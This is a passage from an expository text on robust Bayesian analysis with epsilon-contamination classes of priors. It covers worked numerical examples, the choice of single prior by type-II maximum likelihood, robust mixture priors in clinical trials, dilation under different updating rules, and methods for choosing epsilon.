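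For a reading of 1, the best terrace for the usual interval runs from 0 to 1.81 at a height of 0.254. Its area is 0.46, of which 0.36 comes from the scaled base density and 0.1 from the contamination.

Sivaganesan's paper gives the range as 0.945 to 0.951 for a reading of 1, and 0.861 to 0.963 for a reading of 3. These ranges are too narrow, as one prior from the class shows, the one with the terrace from 2.48 to 4.97. For a reading of 3, the base prior contributes 0.0463 to the average likelihood, with 0.0439 of it inside the interval. The contamination contributes 0.0114 inside the interval and 0.0125 outside it. The interval's posterior probability is then 0.0553/0.0702 = 0.79, below the published minimum of 0.861.

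The printed formula explains much of the discrepancy. It divides the base prior's term by ε but not the contamination's term, so with ε = 0.1 the base prior gets ten times the weight it should. If the exponent in the base prior's average likelihood also lacks a factor of one half, the formula reproduces all four published limits to within 0.001. The correct ranges are 0.914 to 0.958 and 0.789 to 0.972. For a reading of 3, the single-peak requirement cuts the width of the range from 0.42 to 0.18, compared with 0.10 in the published figures.

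Another of Sivaganesan's examples concerns an intelligence test. A child scores 115 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the base prior for the child's true score is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Under this prior, the posterior probability that the true score exceeds 100 is 0.894. With ε = 0.1, arbitrary contamination gives a range of 0.82 to 0.92. The range narrows to 0.89 to 0.91 when Sivaganesan requires the contamination to have a single peak at 100 and a median of 100, so that every prior gives the child an even chance of being above average.

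The lower figure of 0.89 depends on the cap, although Sivaganesan found that the cap made little or no difference. Without it, a prior could put 0.05 of its weight just below 100 and spread another 0.05 very thinly above 100, which satisfies both requirements and gives a probability of 0.85.

### Fixing some of the probabilities

People often find it easier to state the probabilities of a few intervals than to describe the shape of a whole distribution. In 1991, Elías Moreno and Juan Antonio Cano studied contamination classes in which every prior matches such stated probabilities. Moreno, Martinez and Cano extended this idea in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (1996).

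Their example uses the same normal prior and concerns the probability that θ is at most 0. The analyst is sure of the quartiles, so θ has probability 0.25 of lying below −0.954, 0.5 of lying between −0.954 and 0.954, and 0.25 of lying above 0.954. Every contamination must give the three sets these probabilities. It can still put all of a set's probability on one point in that set, so the calculation only has to find the worst point in each set.

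For a reading of 0, the ordinary posterior probability that θ is at most 0 is one half. With ε = 0.2 and arbitrary contamination, it ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, and fixing the quartiles narrows the range to 0.39 to 0.61.

Moreno and colleagues argue that a single ε is unrealistic, because people are usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its body. They therefore let ε vary with θ. If ε is 0.1 in the middle and 0.4 in the tails, the formula removes 10% of the base prior's weight in the middle and 40% in the tails. The contamination has to add back exactly that much, or the total won't be 1. The total is 1 for every allowed contamination only if each set has a fixed probability and ε is constant within it. Under arbitrary contamination, ε has to be the same everywhere.

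With ε = 0 in the middle and 0.5 in both tails, the range for a reading of 0 is 0.43 to 0.57, which is narrower than before even though half the weight in the tails is now uncertain. The tails matter little here because a reading of 0 makes values beyond 0.954 fairly unlikely. (The paper gives the widths of the last two ranges as 0.21 and 0.13, but recalculation gives 0.22 and 0.135.) As a starting point, Moreno and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 in the middle, rising to 0.4 in the tails.

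The same calculation can show where more careful thought about the prior would help. With ε = 0.2 and only one set uncertain at a time, the range is 0.17 wide for the middle set and 0.03 wide for each tail. Asking the expert for more detail about the tails would therefore help little. Moreno and colleagues instead split the middle set at 0 and give each half a probability of 0.25, which reduces the overall range to a width of 0.087.

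They acknowledge that this procedure lets the data influence which questions the expert answers. Another weakness of the example is that the expert's new answer fixes the prior probability of the hypothesis under test, that θ is at most 0, so the range predictably shrinks.

When several quantities are unknown, an expert may know something about each one but not how they are related. For example, the expert may know roughly how heights and incomes each vary but have no idea how they vary together. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) describes work by Michael Lavine and colleagues on contaminations that keep the distribution of each quantity fixed but leave the dependence between them open.

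Requiring priors to match a list of known features doesn't always narrow the bounds. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) studied priors over entire models of the data, where infinitely many features remain free. They proved that if observations have finite precision, a model can match any finite number of features of the true distribution and still make the largest possible prediction error after any number of observations. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, attribute the problem to choosing the worst prior after seeing the data, since this can select a prior under which those data were almost impossible. The result doesn't apply to the normal example because its likelihood is fixed and only one number is unknown.

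### Using the data to choose one prior

Berger and Berliner also proposed applying Bayes' rule only to the prior in the class under which the data were most probable. They called this prior the type-II maximum likelihood prior. Giacomini and colleagues note that economists call this procedure the maximum likelihood updating rule.

In *Robustness of Bayes decisions for normal and lognormal distributions under hierarchical priors*, Sinha and Jayaraman (2010) work through the steps for symmetric single-peaked contaminations. The best-fitting contamination is a flat distribution centered on the base prior's mean, so only its half-width a remains to be chosen. The posterior is a mixture of the posteriors from the base prior and the flat part, with weights updated by the data.

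In the normal example, for a reading of 3, the method selects a flat distribution from −4.13 to 4.13. Its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the posterior mean moves from 2 to 2.14. For a reading of 5, the flat distribution runs from −6.43 to 6.43, its weight rises to 0.69, and the posterior mean moves from 3.33 to 4.38. The method therefore relies on the prior when it agrees with the reading and largely discards it when the two conflict, which many people would consider sensible.

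The standard objection is that this method uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. It treats the agreement between the prior and the data as evidence, even though the analyst chose the prior because it agreed with the data. The effect is severe under arbitrary contamination, because the selected prior has a spike exactly at the sample mean.

Symmetric single-peaked contaminations reduce the damage, because the data determine only the half-width, but they don't remove it. A reading of 1, which is one standard error from the center, gives a half-width of zero, so the contamination is a spike at 0. The posterior probability that θ is exactly 0 is then 0.12, even though nobody had proposed that value as special.

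Sinha and Jayaraman apply the method to the overall mean of 20 groups, using prior guesses of 50, 100 and 150. With ε = 0 the estimates are 115.60, 115.64 and 115.71, and with ε = 0.9 they are 115.65, 115.64 and 115.67. They take this to confirm that the form of such a prior has little effect on the estimate. But even without contamination, the data from the 20 groups had reduced a difference of 100 between the guesses to about 0.1, so the test was easy to pass. The method also considers only one prior for each ε, so it can't show how much the others would change the estimate.

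Peña and Berger (2017) later worked on a stricter version of the idea in *Restricted type II maximum likelihood priors on regression coefficients*. They use the data to choose how widely a prior spreads, but rule out the spikes by not allowing it to be more concentrated than a conventional prior. The resulting answers are typically close to those of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models that rewards fit and penalizes extra coefficients.

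### The rate of change at ε = 0

Statisticians call the shortcut of computing how fast the posterior mean changes at ε = 0 local sensitivity analysis. It avoids most of the search for the worst prior. For a contamination with density q, the rate is

(1/m) ∫ (θ − ρ₀) ℓ(θ) q(θ) dθ,

where ρ₀ is the posterior mean under the base prior, ℓ the likelihood, and m the average likelihood under the base prior. The analyst then takes the largest rate over the allowed contaminations.

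In problems with many unknown quantities, the range is hard to compute because each candidate prior changes both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. The rate can be computed from the base analysis alone, without refitting the model. Given a sample from the base posterior, the rate for any contamination with a density q is the sample average of (θ − ρ₀)q(θ)/π₀(θ), where π₀ is the base prior density. Sivaganesan suggested in 1996 contaminating the distribution of one quantity at a time, because people can judge such distributions more easily.

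The rate becomes less accurate as ε grows because it leaves out the contamination's effect on the denominator of Bayes' rule. This is why it overstated the possible shift after 10,000 readings.

Gustafson raised a more serious doubt by finding that the rate doesn't fall to zero in large samples under arbitrary contamination, and the formula shows why. The most influential spike lies about 1/√n from the posterior mean, so θ − ρ₀ shrinks like 1/√n. But the likelihood at the spike, relative to its average m, grows like √n, and the two effects cancel. With d unknown quantities the relative likelihood grows like n^(d/2), so for two or more quantities the rate can increase without limit as n grows. The rate is then a misleading measure of the prior's influence, which usually vanishes with more data.

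It was unclear whether the problem came from the measure or the class of priors, and Sivaganesan attributed it to the class. If the contaminations have densities below a common limit, the rate falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If their slopes are also limited, or if they are single-peaked with the same peak, it falls like 1/n. The ranges shrink at the same speeds. Fabrizio Ruggeri, who discussed the paper, agreed that the result was encouraging, but pointed out that removing spikes is not enough, because a class containing only smooth densities can still include peaks so narrow that they act like spikes.

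The size of the rate is hard to interpret because it has no natural scale. Moreno and colleagues use it only for comparisons. In their example, for a reading of 0, the rate is 0.87 for the middle set and 0.31 for each of the two tails, which identifies the middle as the influential part without any search for ranges. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014), on estimating the dose of a hazardous substance that produces a chosen level of risk, also makes limited use of the rate. It mixes one alternative prior into the base prior and computes how fast the estimated lower limit on the dose changes at ε = 0.

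### Contaminated priors since the 1990s

In the mid-1990s robust Bayesian analysis was an active field with its own international workshops. Berger's 1994 survey, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, covered both classes of priors and heavy-tailed priors, which automatically limit the damage from a wrong guess. The field has been less active since. The general surveys that Giacomini and colleagues recommend date from 1994 and 2000, and their own review is for economists.

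Economists have a special reason to use sets of priors, because some economic models are set-identified, which means that even unlimited data would only confine the quantity of interest to an interval. Data never change how the prior spreads its weight within that interval, so the prior's influence never fades. Giacomini and colleagues describe one approach that allows every prior within the interval, and another that contaminates a single-prior model with that full set. Suppose one model puts the effect of an interest-rate rise on output at −0.5, while a more cautious model puts it between −1 and 0.3. If the models have posterior weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the posterior mean lies between −0.70 and −0.18. The data can shift these weights if one model fits better than the other.

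Recent work on empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the prior from many similar cases, again uses contaminated priors. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, contaminate the estimated prior and find the contaminated version that makes accurate estimation hardest, as part of a compromise between average and worst-case error. They quote an earlier judgment that the resulting estimator is very difficult to determine and extremely messy, but they compute it for any base prior using modern convex optimization. The contamination in this hardest prior consists of isolated points, with weights that fall off almost exponentially in the tails.

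The most practical descendant is in clinical trials. A trial can recruit fewer control patients if it borrows data on control patients from earlier trials, but the earlier patients may have been different. A robust mixture prior therefore has the form

ω × (prior from the historical data) + (1 − ω) × (vague prior),

with 1 − ω in the role of ε. *WOW* (2025), which proposes a new way to set the weight, traces the standard version to 2014. The formula is the contamination formula, but the contamination is one known distribution. The result is a single posterior with no range, so it protects against one particular failure and doesn't report how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

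Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, study a hypothetical trial with 50 control patients and historical data worth another 100, whose mean response is 0. Individual responses have a standard deviation of 1. With ω = 0.5 and a vague prior of mean 0 and variance 1, a new control mean of 0 raises the weight of the historical prior to 0.85. A mean of 0.3 leaves it at 0.58, and a mean of 0.5 reduces it to 0.09. The intermediate case is the dangerous one because the mixture estimates the control response at about 0.18, which makes the drug look better than it is if the true response is 0.3.

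If the vague prior's variance is very large, it gives every particular result almost no probability, so the historical prior keeps nearly all the weight however badly it fits the current data. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. The usual solution is a vague prior that carries about as much information as one patient, as in the example, but that prior pulls the control estimate toward its own center. Ratta and colleagues show that the false positive rate then approaches 1 as the difference between historical and current patients grows. That result concerns differences so large that any trial team would notice them.

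One proposal is to choose ω and the variance of the vague prior together. In the example, a vague prior with variance 10,000 and ω = 0.01 borrows almost exactly as much from the historical data as one with variance 1 and ω = 0.5. A contamination weight 1 − ω of 0.99 in one analysis can therefore have nearly the same effect as 0.5 in another. The vague prior must be fixed before 1 − ω can be read as the degree of "skepticism" about the historical data, a common reading that appears in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026).

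Some methods set the weight using the trial's own results. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that adds just enough of the vague prior to remove a statistically significant conflict with the new data. The objection about using the data twice also applies here.

Regulators now have to judge such designs. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Its examples of borrowing include Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022 after a phase 3 analysis formally incorporated phase 2 data. They also include analyses of two diabetes drugs in children that drew on adult trials. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026),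 the guidance's core expectations include safeguards for borrowing and an advance evaluation of how the design would perform.

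## When every possible observation widens the bounds

So far, the analyst has updated the contaminated prior using a trusted likelihood. Often no such likelihood is available. The base distribution may instead be a joint distribution over the quantity of interest and the possible observations, and an observation then rules out some of the outcomes. In the three-class example, a test might show that the new case does not belong to class one.

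### Conditioning on an event

Before the test, class two had a probability between 0.18 and 0.28, and class three between 0.09 and 0.19. After the test rules out class one, the base distribution gives class two a probability of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Under the contamination class with ε = 0.1, class two's probability ranges from 0.18/(0.18 + 0.19) = 0.49 to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.09) = 0.76. The width of the interval has grown from 0.10 to 0.27.

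The general rule takes a few lines. Let B be the event that somebody learns. A member of the class gives another event A the conditional probability

P(A | B) = ((1 − ε)P0(A and B) + εQ(A and B)) / ((1 − ε)P0(B) + εQ(B)).

This is a mixture of P0(A | B) and Q(A | B), in which the contamination has the share

εQ(B) / ((1 − ε)P0(B) + εQ(B)).

The share is 0 if Q puts no weight on B. It is largest if Q puts all its weight on B, and it then equals

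ε' = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)P0(B)).

Smaller shares are possible too, but they add no new distributions, because a contamination class with a small ε lies inside the one with a larger ε. The result is therefore exactly the contamination class around P0(· | B) with weight ε'. For "not class one", ε' is 0.1/0.37 = 0.27, as in the example. (Huber's formula for general likelihoods gives the same bounds when the likelihood is 1 inside B and 0 outside.)

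Learning B divides the odds on the contamination by P0(B), which is at most 1, so ε' is never smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, learning an event of base probability 0.5 raises the weight to 0.18, an event of probability 0.1 raises it to 0.53, and an event of probability 0.01 raises it to 0.92. In the two-step lottery, the worst case assumes that the unreliable source predicted B with certainty, whatever event B is, while the reliable source gave it only probability P0(B).

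The bounds widen a lot when the observation is detailed. Suppose the base distribution describes eleven independent tosses of a fair coin, with ε = 0.1, and we see the first ten. Every sequence of ten has a base probability of 1/1024, so whichever one we see, ε' is 0.991 and the probability of heads on the eleventh toss is between 0.004 and 0.996. A continuous measurement widens the bounds even more, because an exact reading has base probability 0, and ε' approaches 1 as we record the reading more precisely.

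In the pump example, trusting the likelihood narrowed the bounds. With ε = 0.2 and the sensor's likelihood treated as exact, the probability of a crack was between 0.43 and 0.69 after an alarm and between 0.05 and 0.12 after silence. If the same contamination applies to the seal and the sensor together, the ranges widen to 0.28 to 0.72 and 0.04 to 0.31. The extra width comes from contaminations in which the sensor works differently from what the engineer believes.

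### Two coin tosses

Someone tosses two fair coins, and the base distribution gives each of the four results a probability of 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the first toss fell heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. If we then learn that the second toss fell heads, which had a base probability of 0.5, ε' is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and the bounds for the first toss widen to 0.41 and 0.59. Tails on the second toss also had a base probability of 0.5, so learning of it would widen the bounds by the same amount.

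Statisticians call this effect dilation. A set of possible observations dilates an event if every observation in the set would widen the bounds on the event's probability, moving at least one end outward and neither end inward. I. J. Good described the effect in 1974. It can't happen with a single distribution, because the event's probability is then a weighted average of its conditional probabilities given each observation, so it can't lie outside their range.

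That law also holds for each member of the class. The upper bound of 0.59 after heads comes from the member that puts the free tenth on "both heads". If the second toss is tails, that member gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.5, so its overall probability of heads on the first toss is 0.55 × 0.59 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.55. The upper bound after tails comes from a different member, which puts the free tenth on "first heads, second tails", and no member gives 0.59 in both cases.

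### When contamination classes dilate

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied the conditions under which this happens, with contamination classes among their main cases. For these classes the condition follows from the formula for ε'. Learning B pushes the lower bound of A downward if

P0(A | B) < P0(A) × (1 + ε(1 − P0(B))/P0(B)),

and it pushes the upper bound upward if the same inequality holds with "not A" in place of A. Dilation occurs when both inequalities hold for every possible observation B.

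If A is independent of the observations under the base distribution, then P0(A | B) = P0(A), and both inequalities hold for any ε above 0 unless A or an observation is certain or impossible. So even ε = 0.001 causes dilation in the coin toss example, though the bounds widen only from 0.4995–0.5005 to 0.499–0.501.

Dependence between the tosses can prevent dilation. Suppose the base distribution gives the two coins a 0.6 probability of matching, so that P0(first heads | second heads) is 0.6. The bounds on the probability that the first toss is heads are then 0.49 to 0.67 if the second is heads and 0.33 to 0.51 if it is tails. Both intervals are wider than the original 0.45 to 0.55, but neither contains it, because heads shifts the interval up and tails shifts it down. With ε = 0.1, dilation occurs only if the base probability of a match is between 0.45 and 0.55.

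Avoiding dilation takes much stronger dependence when there are many possible observations. Take a test with a hundred equally likely readings and an event A of base probability 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the inequality for the lower bound becomes P0(A | B) < 0.5 × 10.9, which is always true. Every reading therefore dilates A, even if the test is a perfect indicator of A under the base distribution. After a reading that makes A certain under the base distribution, the bounds on A's probability are 0.08 and 1. This does not show that the test is worthless. The bounds are wide because the class allows a tenth of the probability to sit on the one reading that turned up, which has a base probability of only 0.01.

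Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved a more general theorem, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) uses in its comparison of updating rules. Two alternative observations can dilate the bounds on an event only if the event is independent of them under some distribution in the set. The converse is false. For example, if the base probability that the coins match is 0.553, the tosses are independent under some distribution in the set, but there is no dilation.

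Whether dilation occurs also depends on the choice of neighborhood. Seidenfeld and Wasserman characterized the neighborhoods of a uniform distribution that are immune to dilation. The density-ratio neighborhood is immune because its bounds on an event depend only on the event's base probability and rise with it, so an observation that lowers the lower bound also lowers the upper bound. For the two coins with a parameter of 0.1, its bounds on the first toss are 0.474 and 0.526 both before and after we learn the result of the second. The total variation bounds widen from 0.40–0.60 to 0.30–0.70.

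In 1997, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measured the extent of dilation and showed that it persists in large samples for some robust Bayesian models. For a contamination class, the width of the bounds grows by

ε' − ε = ε(1 − ε)(1 − P0(B)) / (ε + (1 − ε)P0(B)),

which is 0.08 for the coins. It depends on how surprising the observation was and not on the event in question, provided the observation leaves that event undecided. The large-sample result belongs with the earlier 95% interval whose lower probability kept falling as readings accumulated.

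### Three rules for updating

So far we have applied Bayes' rule to every member and reported the extremes, which statisticians call the generalized Bayes rule. Two alternatives come from the theory of belief functions. Dempster's rule divides upper probabilities, and the geometric rule divides lower ones:

Dempster: upper(A | B) = upper(A and B) / upper(B),
geometric: lower(A | B) = lower(A and B) / lower(B).

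For each rule, the other bound follows from the event's complement. For the coins, Dempster's rule gives an upper probability of 0.325/0.55 = 0.59, the same as under the generalized Bayes rule. The geometric rule gives a lower probability of 0.225/0.45 = 0.5 and, by symmetry, an upper probability of 0.5, so no imprecision remains.

Both results hold for every contamination class, and the weights on sets of outcomes show why. Here each of the four outcomes has weight 0.225, and the set of all four has weight 0.1. Dempster's rule keeps the part of each set that lies inside B. Two of the single outcomes remain, and the 0.1 moves to the pair of outcomes in which the second toss fell heads. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.55, gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The geometric rule keeps only the sets that already lie inside B, so it drops the 0.1 and leaves P0(· | B).

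Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, a reply to Gong and Meng, describe all three rules as applying Bayes' rule to different members of the set. The table shows which members each rule keeps and includes the three prisoners puzzle, in which the rules disagree more. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not, and nobody knows which name the guard prefers to give when neither will be paroled.

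| Rule | Members it keeps after B | First toss is heads | Prisoner A is paroled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | | 0.45–0.55 | 1/3 |
| Generalized Bayes | All | 0.41–0.59 | 0–1/2 |
| Dempster's | Those that make B most probable | 0.41–0.59 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | Those that make B least probable | 0.5 | 0 |

The entries in the last two columns are the same whichever way the second coin fell and whichever name the guard gave. Dempster's rule is untenable for the prisoners because it raises A's chances from 1/3 to 1/2 after either name. A person who bets by it will sell a ticket on A's parole for a little over 1/3 today, buy it back for nearly 1/2 tomorrow, and lose money for certain, which is called a sure loss. The geometric rule produces a sure loss in the other direction. Gong and Meng show that the generalized Bayes rule never produces a sure loss, and that its bounds are always at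 least as wide as those of the other two.

With contamination classes, none of the rules leads to a sure loss, but the geometric rule narrows the bounds on the first toss to exactly 0.5 whichever way the second coin falls. This is a problem because, if either result would remove the doubt, it is hard to justify having the doubt beforehand. The bounds narrow because the rule gives Q no weight on the observed result, so after heads, for example, all of Q's weight is on tails. Even an irrelevant observation has this effect. If the joint base distribution covers the three-class case and an unrelated coin, learning how the coin fell narrows the interval for class one from 0.63–0.73 to exactly 0.7.

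Dempster's rule makes the opposite assumption, that the contamination put all its weight on the observed event B. Augustin and Schollmeyer connect the rule with type-II maximum likelihood. It gives the same bounds as the generalized Bayes rule here because the distributions that attain those bounds already put all their contamination weight on B.

Augustin and Schollmeyer also suggest compromises. One keeps only the members that give "not B" a probability of at least α times its upper probability, so that α = 0 is the generalized Bayes rule and α = 1 the geometric rule. In the coin example, values of α up to 0.82 give the same bounds as the generalized Bayes rule, and α = 0.9 gives 0.446 to 0.554, which is still a slight dilation. The corresponding compromise with Dempster's rule has no effect on a contamination class at any α. They concede that such rules are not coherent in Walley's sense.

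Gong and Meng found that whenever a pair of possible observations dilates an event under one of the two alternative rules, it narrows the bounds under the other. Switching to the rule that doesn't dilate therefore means accepting bounds that shrink whichever observation occurs. One name for this is *constriction*, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as a reason to look for rules that allow constriction.

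According to the survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), every belief function corresponds to a credal set. But many researchers in the belief-function tradition reject the idea that a belief function's values are bounds on a true probability, and for them the comparison between Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule is irrelevant.

### Does dilation count against sets of probabilities?

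Critics favor a more extreme case than the contaminated coins. Suppose we know that two coins are each fair but know nothing about how their tosses are related. The probability that the first lands heads is exactly 1/2. Once we learn how the second landed, whichever way it fell, the bounds on that probability become 0 and 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) concludes that the original opinion looks too precise, the later one too imprecise, or both.

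The two opinions are about different probabilities, though. Knowing that the first coin is fair tells us how often it lands heads overall, but not how often it lands heads when the second coin does. That could be always, if the coins always match, or never, if they never match. Anyone who still says 1/2 after learning how the second coin landed is assuming that the tosses are unrelated, which we weren't told.

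We usually know that tosses of ordinary coins are unrelated, and then the critics have a point against the contaminated class, because it includes distributions that link the tosses, such as the one with the free tenth on "both heads". If we instead contaminate each coin separately and keep only the distributions that make the tosses independent, the probability of heads on the first toss stays between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever we learn about the second toss.

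Another objection is that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out this conflict in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. On the contaminated coins, a person who would pay 0.43 for a ticket worth 1 if the first toss is heads would refuse that price after learning the result of the second toss, whichever way it fell. Ignoring that result and keeping the old bounds would again treat the tosses as unrelated, but under the "both heads" member, learning that the second toss was heads raises the probability of heads on the first from 0.55 to 0.59.

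How much the widening matters depends on how the bounds are used. Gong and Meng find dilation troubling if the interval estimates some true probability, because inference is supposed to narrow the interval. The wider bounds do less harm as betting prices. After the news, the person buys at 0.41 or less and sells at 0.59 or more, so they turn down some bets they would have taken before, but no combination of bets they accept guarantees a loss.

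*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* proposes keeping sets of probabilities and adding higher levels that express opinions about the opinions below them. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level gives ordinary confidences that effectively don't dilate, a result that rests partly on a conjecture. For the two fair coins, the higher levels would have to include opinions about how the tosses are related, which the example leaves unknown.

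## Choosing epsilon

The examples so far have assumed a value of ε, usually 0.1, but in practice somebody has to choose it. Data can show that a value is too small, but under arbitrary contamination they can't show that a value is too large.

### What the data can rule out

Suppose the base distribution is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and over a large number of cases the classes occur in proportions (0.65, 0.2, 0.15). As before, ε must be at least the largest fraction by which any class falls short of its base probability. Class one has the largest, 0.05/0.7 ≈ 0.071. At that value of ε, the contaminating distribution is (0, 0.2, 0.8).

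But ε = 0.2 with contamination (0.45, 0.2, 0.35) produces exactly the same proportions, and so does ε = 1 with every case coming from the contamination. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, show why this always happens. If a mixture fits with weight ε, we can move a further share γ of the base distribution into the contamination:

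(1 − ε)P0 + εQ = (1 − ε − γ)P0 + (ε + γ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + γP0)/(ε + γ).

Arbitrary contamination allows Q′, so no amount of data can separate the two descriptions. Patra and Sen therefore estimate the smallest compatible weight. It is smaller than the true one whenever Q itself contains a share of P0:

smallest compatible ε = ε × (1 − lowest ratio of Q to P0).

In Tukey's mixture, the bad readings have the same center as the good ones and three times the spread. The ratio of their density to that of the good readings is lowest at the center, where it is 1/3, so if the true ε is 0.05, the smallest compatible ε is about 0.033. If the bad readings instead had the same spread and a different center, the ratio would fall toward zero far out on the opposite side, and the smallest compatible ε would equal the true one. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) calls the condition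 that Q contains no share of P0 "irreducibility". This condition makes ε identifiable, but it is an assumption about Q, and arbitrary contamination allows any Q.

Patra and Sen estimate ε from a finite sample by trying candidate values. For each one, they subtract (1 − ε) times the base cumulative distribution from the observed one and divide by ε, which should leave the cumulative distribution of Q. If ε is too small, the result decreases somewhere or leaves the range from 0 to 1, which no cumulative distribution can do. Their estimate is the smallest ε for which sampling error could explain these violations. For continuous measurements, they also derive a lower confidence bound on ε that holds at any sample size, whatever Q is. No upper bound below 1 can hold as generally, because ε = 1 always fits.

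That method needs a base distribution that is completely known. In Huber's problem the center of the good readings is unknown too, and ignorance of ε then has a high price. The median doesn't use ε, so the estimate itself doesn't suffer, but a confidence interval has to allow for the possible bias, which does depend on ε. Luo and Gao worked out the price in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024). For n readings with a known spread of 1, the best interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε if we know ε. If we don't, the length is of order

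1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

For 10,000 normally distributed readings with 1% contamination, the shortest reliable confidence interval for the center is about 0.02 standard deviations long if epsilon is known and 0.80 if it is unknown, leaving out constant factors. When epsilon is unknown, the interval can't be short even if contamination is slight, because it must still cover the center if some of the apparently good readings are bad.

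The gap persists in related problems. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) reports it for proportions, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the case of many dimensions. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) studied a weaker kind of contamination, where bad readings have shifted means but the same measurement noise as good ones. If neither ε nor the size of the noise is known, the interval still can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), which is 0.32 at 10,000 readings. Even a rough upper limit on ε from outside the data is therefore very useful.

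### An error rate

When the concern is bad records, ε is the proportion of records that are bad, and an audit can estimate it. If someone checks 200 randomly chosen records against the originals and finds 6 wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 6%. The upper limit is the safer choice for ε, since the earlier results on testing showed that underestimating ε can ruin a test.

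An audit also gives a value of ε that can be justified to people who distrust the analyst. But it counts only the errors that a check can reveal. If the original record was wrong or the instrument had drifted, comparing the copy with the record will not reveal the error. An audit also can't help set ε for a prior or a prediction.

### Asking how wrong a probability might be

For a prior, ε naturally comes from the person who stated it. The engineer who gave a cracked seal a probability of 0.2 might say that it could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.3. The lower figure requires (1 − ε) × 0.2 = 0.15, so ε = 0.25. The upper figure requires 0.8ε = 0.1, so ε = 0.125. The class must include both figures, so we take ε = 0.25. The range is then 0.15 to 0.40, which is wider at the top than the engineer asked for.

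The mismatch gets worse for rare events. If a failure has a stated probability of one in a thousand but might be half as likely, ε has to be 0.5, which raises the upper probability to about 0.5. Someone who thinks a small probability may be off by a factor of two doesn't mean that it could be that high. Such answers are a sign that the density-ratio neighborhood would fit better than contamination.

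A person's buying and selling prices provide a check on their answers. Under contamination, the gap between the upper and lower expectation of any quantity is ε times the gap between its largest and smallest values. For the contract with payoffs from −20 to 10, bounds of 2.5 and 5.5 imply ε = 3/30 = 0.1. If the same person's prices for another contract imply 0.4, no single ε describes their doubt. An engineering paper, *Identification of imprecision in data using ε-contamination advanced uncertainty model* (2021), uses the lowest and highest expectations of a test quantity in a similar way, with the design of a clutch as an example.

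People can also choose ε by imagining a surprising observation and asking whether they would still mostly trust the base distribution after it. Learning an event B can raise the weight of the contamination to as much as one half if the base probability of B is ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.11 for ε = 0.1. Someone who would still mostly trust a forecast after seeing an outcome it gave a 1% probability therefore needs an ε of about 0.01 or less. This question is often easier to answer than a direct one about ε, although it too depends on the person's imagination.

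### The number of observations

If the base distribution comes from counts, ε can depend on the number of observations. A rule for this comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley (1996) introduced in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* using the example of a closed bag of colored marbles. We draw blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, putting each marble back, and want the probability that the next one is red.

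A Dirichlet prior has a strength s and a center t, which lists a prior probability for each category. It acts like s imaginary observations divided among the categories in the proportions t. If a category has turned up a times in n observations, its probability for the next observation is (a + st)/(n + s), where t is now its own prior probability. Choosing t requires an opinion about the bag. Walley keeps s fixed and uses every possible t, which gives

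lower probability = a/(n + s),
upper probability = (a + s)/(n + s).

The interval is the one we would get if there were s extra observations whose categories we couldn't see. Before any data, it runs from 0 to 1. The lower bound a/(n + s) is n/(n + s) times the observed frequency a/n, so the bounds are exactly those of a contamination class around the observed frequencies with ε = s/(n + s). Utkin and colleagues use this rule.

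In the three-class example the counts are 7, 2 and 1. With s = 1, ε is 1/11 (0.091), and the probability of class one lies between 7/11 (0.636) and 8/11 (0.727). The table shows how these values change as cases accumulate in the same proportions.

| Cases | ε, s = 1 | Class one, s = 1 | ε, s = 2 | Class one, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.636–0.727 | 0.167 | 0.583–0.750 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.693–0.703 | 0.0196 | 0.686–0.706 |
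| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.6993–0.7003 | 0.0020 | 0.6986–0.7006 |

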